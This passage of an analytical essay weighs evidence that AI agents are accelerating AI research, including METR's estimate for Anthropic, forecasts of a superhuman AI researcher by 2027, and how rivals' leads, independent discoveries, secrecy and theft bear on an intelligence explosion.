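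The agents are far better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Such gaps can hold back the whole effort. If machines did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast. This is the best form of Hanson's point about modules, since a few weak abilities would be enough to slow the loop.

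Researchers told OpenAI that the agents had poor research judgment. When the company sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. So AI has begun to contribute to the kind of discovery that could matter for an intelligence explosion.

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Some of the ratings behind this figure came from Claude itself.

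METR went further and tried to measure the effect on progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic had just adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale, which could be one of those factors.

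METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. We would expect a gap like this if Anthropic were pulling ahead through feedback that its rivals lacked. But METR says the gap could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more research labour a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress would imply. AI improves through both larger training runs and better methods. If each normally contributes half, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, with an elasticity of 1, so tripling the pace of better methods would take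 nine times as much labour (three squared). If training runs contribute less, the multiple can be as low as four. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she guesses that researchers must now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic's staff estimate the speedup at about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. OpenAI's survey seems to show a smaller effect. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, that answer means 60 people with agents can do about as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The questions were different, and people are bad at answering both kinds, so neither figure deserves much weight.

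Still, METR's result is evidence against the view that a lack of computing power already blocks the loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) If labour couldn't replace any computing power, AI agents would hardly have sped up progress. But an obstacle that appears only at five or ten times the old pace wouldn't have shown up yet.

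### One insight or many

Many people now expect an intelligence explosion without expecting anyone to find a theory of intelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

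Their methods extrapolate the recent growth in AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments to run), the speedup that Anthropic's staff report, and the share of research tasks that AI carries out. These trends combine many improvements, none of which is a sudden insight.

Their record gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable targets had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. The new forecast and Cotra's and Mowshowitz's posts also all depend more on METR's report than on anything else, so they are three readings of the same evidence, most of which the writers couldn't see.

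Kokotajlo discussed the forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on a podcast published in late November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil describes the explosion as a loop in which AI uses a fixed stock of chips more and more efficiently, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of this in the next three years, because he sees too little evidence that the loop would continue for long enough. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree about the returns to many improvements, and neither forecast depends on a single great insight.

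Kokotajlo does expect better learning methods. He thinks today's limitations, such as how much data AI systems need, will "melt away" as progress accelerates after AI research is fully automated. In that case, the explosion would come first and produce the theory of intelligence, if there is one, which is the reverse of a discovery-driven foom.

Hanson's argument about betterness has little force against this kind of explosion, because a company running 100,000 AI researchers could improve intelligence in thousands of places instead of having to find one. But his argument about projects and the world still applies, since rivals would have AI researchers too. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. If it also needed better chips and more factories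 to make them, they argue, it would spread over many industries and countries, much as in Hanson's blacksmith story.

### What a head start is worth

Hanson is right that equal feedback doesn't lengthen a leader's head start in months. But the same head start can become a much larger difference in ability. Suppose two rivals follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the leader is 16 percent ahead after its first three months. By month 37 it's almost four times as able as its rival, and over the next three months the gap grows without limit. If each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the last, the lead shrinks from 21 percent to 11 percent between month 3 and month 37.

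A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive in a fast explosion but matter little in a slow one. This supports Bostrom, but only if the rivals are roughly equal in size. A small project would first have to catch up with companies that have far more computers.

Leads in AI have mostly been short. When OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and didn't publish the training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights (the model's internal numbers) and a description of its training. Knowing that the approach worked apparently gave rivals much of what they needed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on one widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot promised to publish the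 model's weights within two weeks. Such rankings leave out models that companies haven't released, so they may understate the leaders' advantage.

Rivals can also make the same discovery without copying. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. The 3-SAT result of October 2026 is a recent example. By Anthropic's account, its model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Other researchers then posted simpler proofs within days. If companies have similar AI systems working on the same questions, we should expect more near-simultaneous discoveries.

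The 3-SAT problem was famous and precisely stated, so both companies knew what to look for. A new theory of learning might be harder to specify in advance, which would make a tie less likely. But every AI company is already looking for methods that reach the same pretraining loss with less computing power, which is also a precise goal.

The cryptographic findings of December 2026 show that companies can keep some results to themselves. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't simply repeat the work. But the two companies found such weaknesses at about the same time, so secrecy did less to keep each one ahead of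 its closest rival than ahead of the public.

Anthropic is secretive about AI research too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes it knows things that its rivals don't and that would help them. The public doesn't know whether that knowledge is one large secret or hundreds of small ones.

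Theft could end a lead at any stage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026) that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through the explosion, and that American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if their own models were going wrong.

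A compact theory would be especially easy to steal, since an employee could remember it. If the method runs on a gaming computer, as Byrnes expects, a thief could catch up almost at once. Thousands of others could do the same if the theory leaked. If the method needs a huge data centre, only a few companies and governments could use a stolen theory.
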